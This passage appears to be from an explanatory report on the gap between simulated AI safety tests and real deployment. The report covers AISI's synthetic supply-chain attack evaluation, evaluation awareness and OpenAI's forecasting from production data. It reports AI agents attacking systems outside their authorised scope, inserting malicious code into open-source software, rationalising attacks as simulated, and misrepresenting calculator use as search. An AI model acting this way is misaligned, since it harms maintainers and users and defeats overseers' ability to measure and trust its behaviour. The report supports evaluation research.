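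Repeating such runs to measure how often this happens could harm real people. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe AISI's alternative, in which prompts, verdicts and environment are all synthetic:

1. A language model writes 100 scenarios, with guidance on which situations are likely to lead to unauthorised attacks.
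2. Most scenarios start partway through a hacking exercise, with a summary of earlier attempts that all failed. The instructions list the networks that the agent may attack.
3. Another model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, makes up the result of every command and plays any people the agent contacts. If the agent notices a mistake, this model can go back and correct it.
4. Language models grade the runs, using instructions that the researchers checked against human reviews.

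The most serious outcome was a supply-chain attack, in which the agent tries to insert malicious code into open-source software outside the exercise. In tests by Souly and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra tried to do this in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). They saw no such attacks by the older GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios. They had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs meant to block this kind of activity.

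These percentages describe the models' behaviour in the chosen scenarios. Reading them as field rates would require several further pieces of evidence:

- The developer would need to know how often deployed agents meet such situations. If one run in 10,000 resembled the scenarios and the 29.2% carried over, there would be about three attacks per 100,000 runs from this source.
- The instructions would have to resemble those that real operators write. On the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks in early tests, adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" reduced attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Even if the runs were independent, a 95% interval for the second rate would extend from about 2% to 20%.
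- Someone would have to measure what share of these attacks the classifiers and other safeguards stop.
- The simulated obstacles would have to be as hard as real ones. Many runs ended while the agent was still trying to create a false account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. Real software maintainers may also be harder or easier to deceive than simulated ones.

A paired sample could correct the simulated rate, but collecting one would mean letting the agent attack real targets. In the earlier runs, agents took two such actions outside simulation, which is too few to estimate a rate. AISI considers it a possible cause that it had not told those agents exactly how they could use the internet. This is consistent with the large effect of adding one sentence in the simulation.

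The ranking of the two models may not hold in actual use either. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a result from OpenAI in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, the reverse of AISI's ranking. OpenAI also describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. Both rankings can be right because the scenarios differ. A developer would have to know which set of scenarios is closer to actual use before concluding that either model is safer.

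More realistic environments also differ from the field. AISI later built Zero Energy, a fictional company's network that runs real software, so no language model has to invent the results of commands. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run. But the network had no human defenders, real users or cloud identity services, one Windows protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. These differences mostly favour the attacker, though AISI notes that a larger budget or a human guiding the agent might improve the results. The 100% success rate on this range is therefore not an estimate of the success rate against real companies.

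### When the model recognises the test

In the earlier cases, errors changed because simulated inputs or physics differed from real ones. A language model can also infer from such differences that it is being tested, and behave differently as a result. The ability to tell a test from ordinary use is called evaluation awareness. It adds a response mismatch that depends on which clues the model detects and how they change its behavior, so the mismatch can change with every new model even if the simulator stays the same.

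Simulated tests can understate or overstate a model's failure rate in the field. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences. Suppose a model recognises 60% of tests, and fails in 0.1% of those and 2% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 0.86%. If it mistakes 5% of real cases for tests, and the same two failure rates apply, its field rate is 1.9%. Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test does not fix this, because the model may recognise other tests without mentioning them, and the remaining runs may involve different kinds of task from the discarded ones.

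AISI's results may err in the opposite direction. Souly and colleagues found that, in its written reasoning, Astra often discussed whether its environment was real and sometimes justified attacking on the grounds that it was simulated. Astra did this more often than the older models, so awareness may explain part of the increase from 6% to 29%, though they cannot say how much. Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence was false. In one case it miscounted a 64-character string as 63 characters and concluded that the string was artificial. Its stated reason may therefore have been an excuse for the attack rather than the cause.

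Studies find fairly consistently that models' internal signals differ between test and deployment prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on these signals in six models, and it separated the two kinds of prompt better than chance in all six. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) had found similar internal representations and concluded that models may easily recognise current tests for deception. One outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

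There is less agreement on how much awareness changes behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took more covert actions after researchers removed the models' reasoning about being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and another in which stated awareness had little effect. A gap below 1% is reassuring for common failures, but it could still be a large relative error for rare ones, as with the robot simulators.

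Better simulation can remove only some of the clues that a model is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of AISI's own work with Claude Code, a programming agent, to separate clues in the environment from clues in the task. An evaluator can make the files and tools more realistic. But some safety tests need high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to a model, so the task alone is a reason to suspect a test.

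### Tests built from production data

Developers with many users can replace invented prompts with recorded ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
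2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. A grader, itself a language model, checks each answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of answers with each kind is the forecast for the new model.
4. After release, they apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Simulated deployment greatly reduces the clues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own conversations and tasks, and it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. On this and two other measures of awareness, the rates in simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar check for a model called Beam. Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as in deployment, except in tests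 that try to talk it out of its safety rules. This check detects awareness only when a model puts it into words.

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with behaviour in deployment for several models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before anyone on the team saw the results, although they had improved the method after the model's release. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, forecasts that get only the order of magnitude right are enough for a high correlation.

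A harder baseline to beat is the simple forecast that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Simulated deployment did better than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, so the results did not support the team's main hypothesis. It was more useful when rates changed. In eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer to the actual rate than the simple forecast was. Across all the releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

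The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low, and so understated the risk, in six of nine categories of prohibited content, including the first three in the table. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

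Williams and colleagues traced such errors by rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The prompts then matched, so any remaining difference from the deployed rate was a response mismatch. They measured input mismatch by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated answers to old conversations with its simulated answers to new ones. Most of the largest errors came from response mismatch, and without it the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Using real prompts had therefore removed much of the input mismatch, but a 21-fold error remained. They suspect that the software that generated the test answers differed from the production software, and report that they have since fixed this.

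The comparison also doesn't test the grader's verdicts, because the same grader produced both the forecasts and the "actual" rates. If it missed half of all deceptive answers before and after release, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly while the true rate was twice as high. PPI could correct this with human labels on a random sample of deployed conversations, but the sample would have to be large. If misbehaviour occurs in one in 10,000 answers, 10,000 labelled answers would contain one case on average. Unless the grader is wrong less often than that, Dorner and colleagues' limit applies, and using the grader can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

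Outside evaluators rarely have access to recent production data, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI data. The WildChat forecasts are useful for a rough comparison of risks, but too imprecise to show that a failure rate is below a strict limit.

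Recorded prompts are not enough to test agents, because the result of each command depends on files and services that may have changed. Williams and colleagues tested a simulated environment on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's programming agent. GPT-5.4 simulated the results of commands, with access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past results, and read-only online services. Another program, also based on GPT-5.4, then tried to identify the real session in pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated session in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic for ordinary programming, at least as judged by GPT-5.4. It does not cover situations that earlier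 agents never encountered, such as the hacking exercises in AISI's test.

Recorded data also contain few of the rarest failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and using weights to correct for the oversampling, as in rare-event simulation for cars. They add that this method could still miss failures that arise only when a new model gains an ability or a tool that the old conversations never required.
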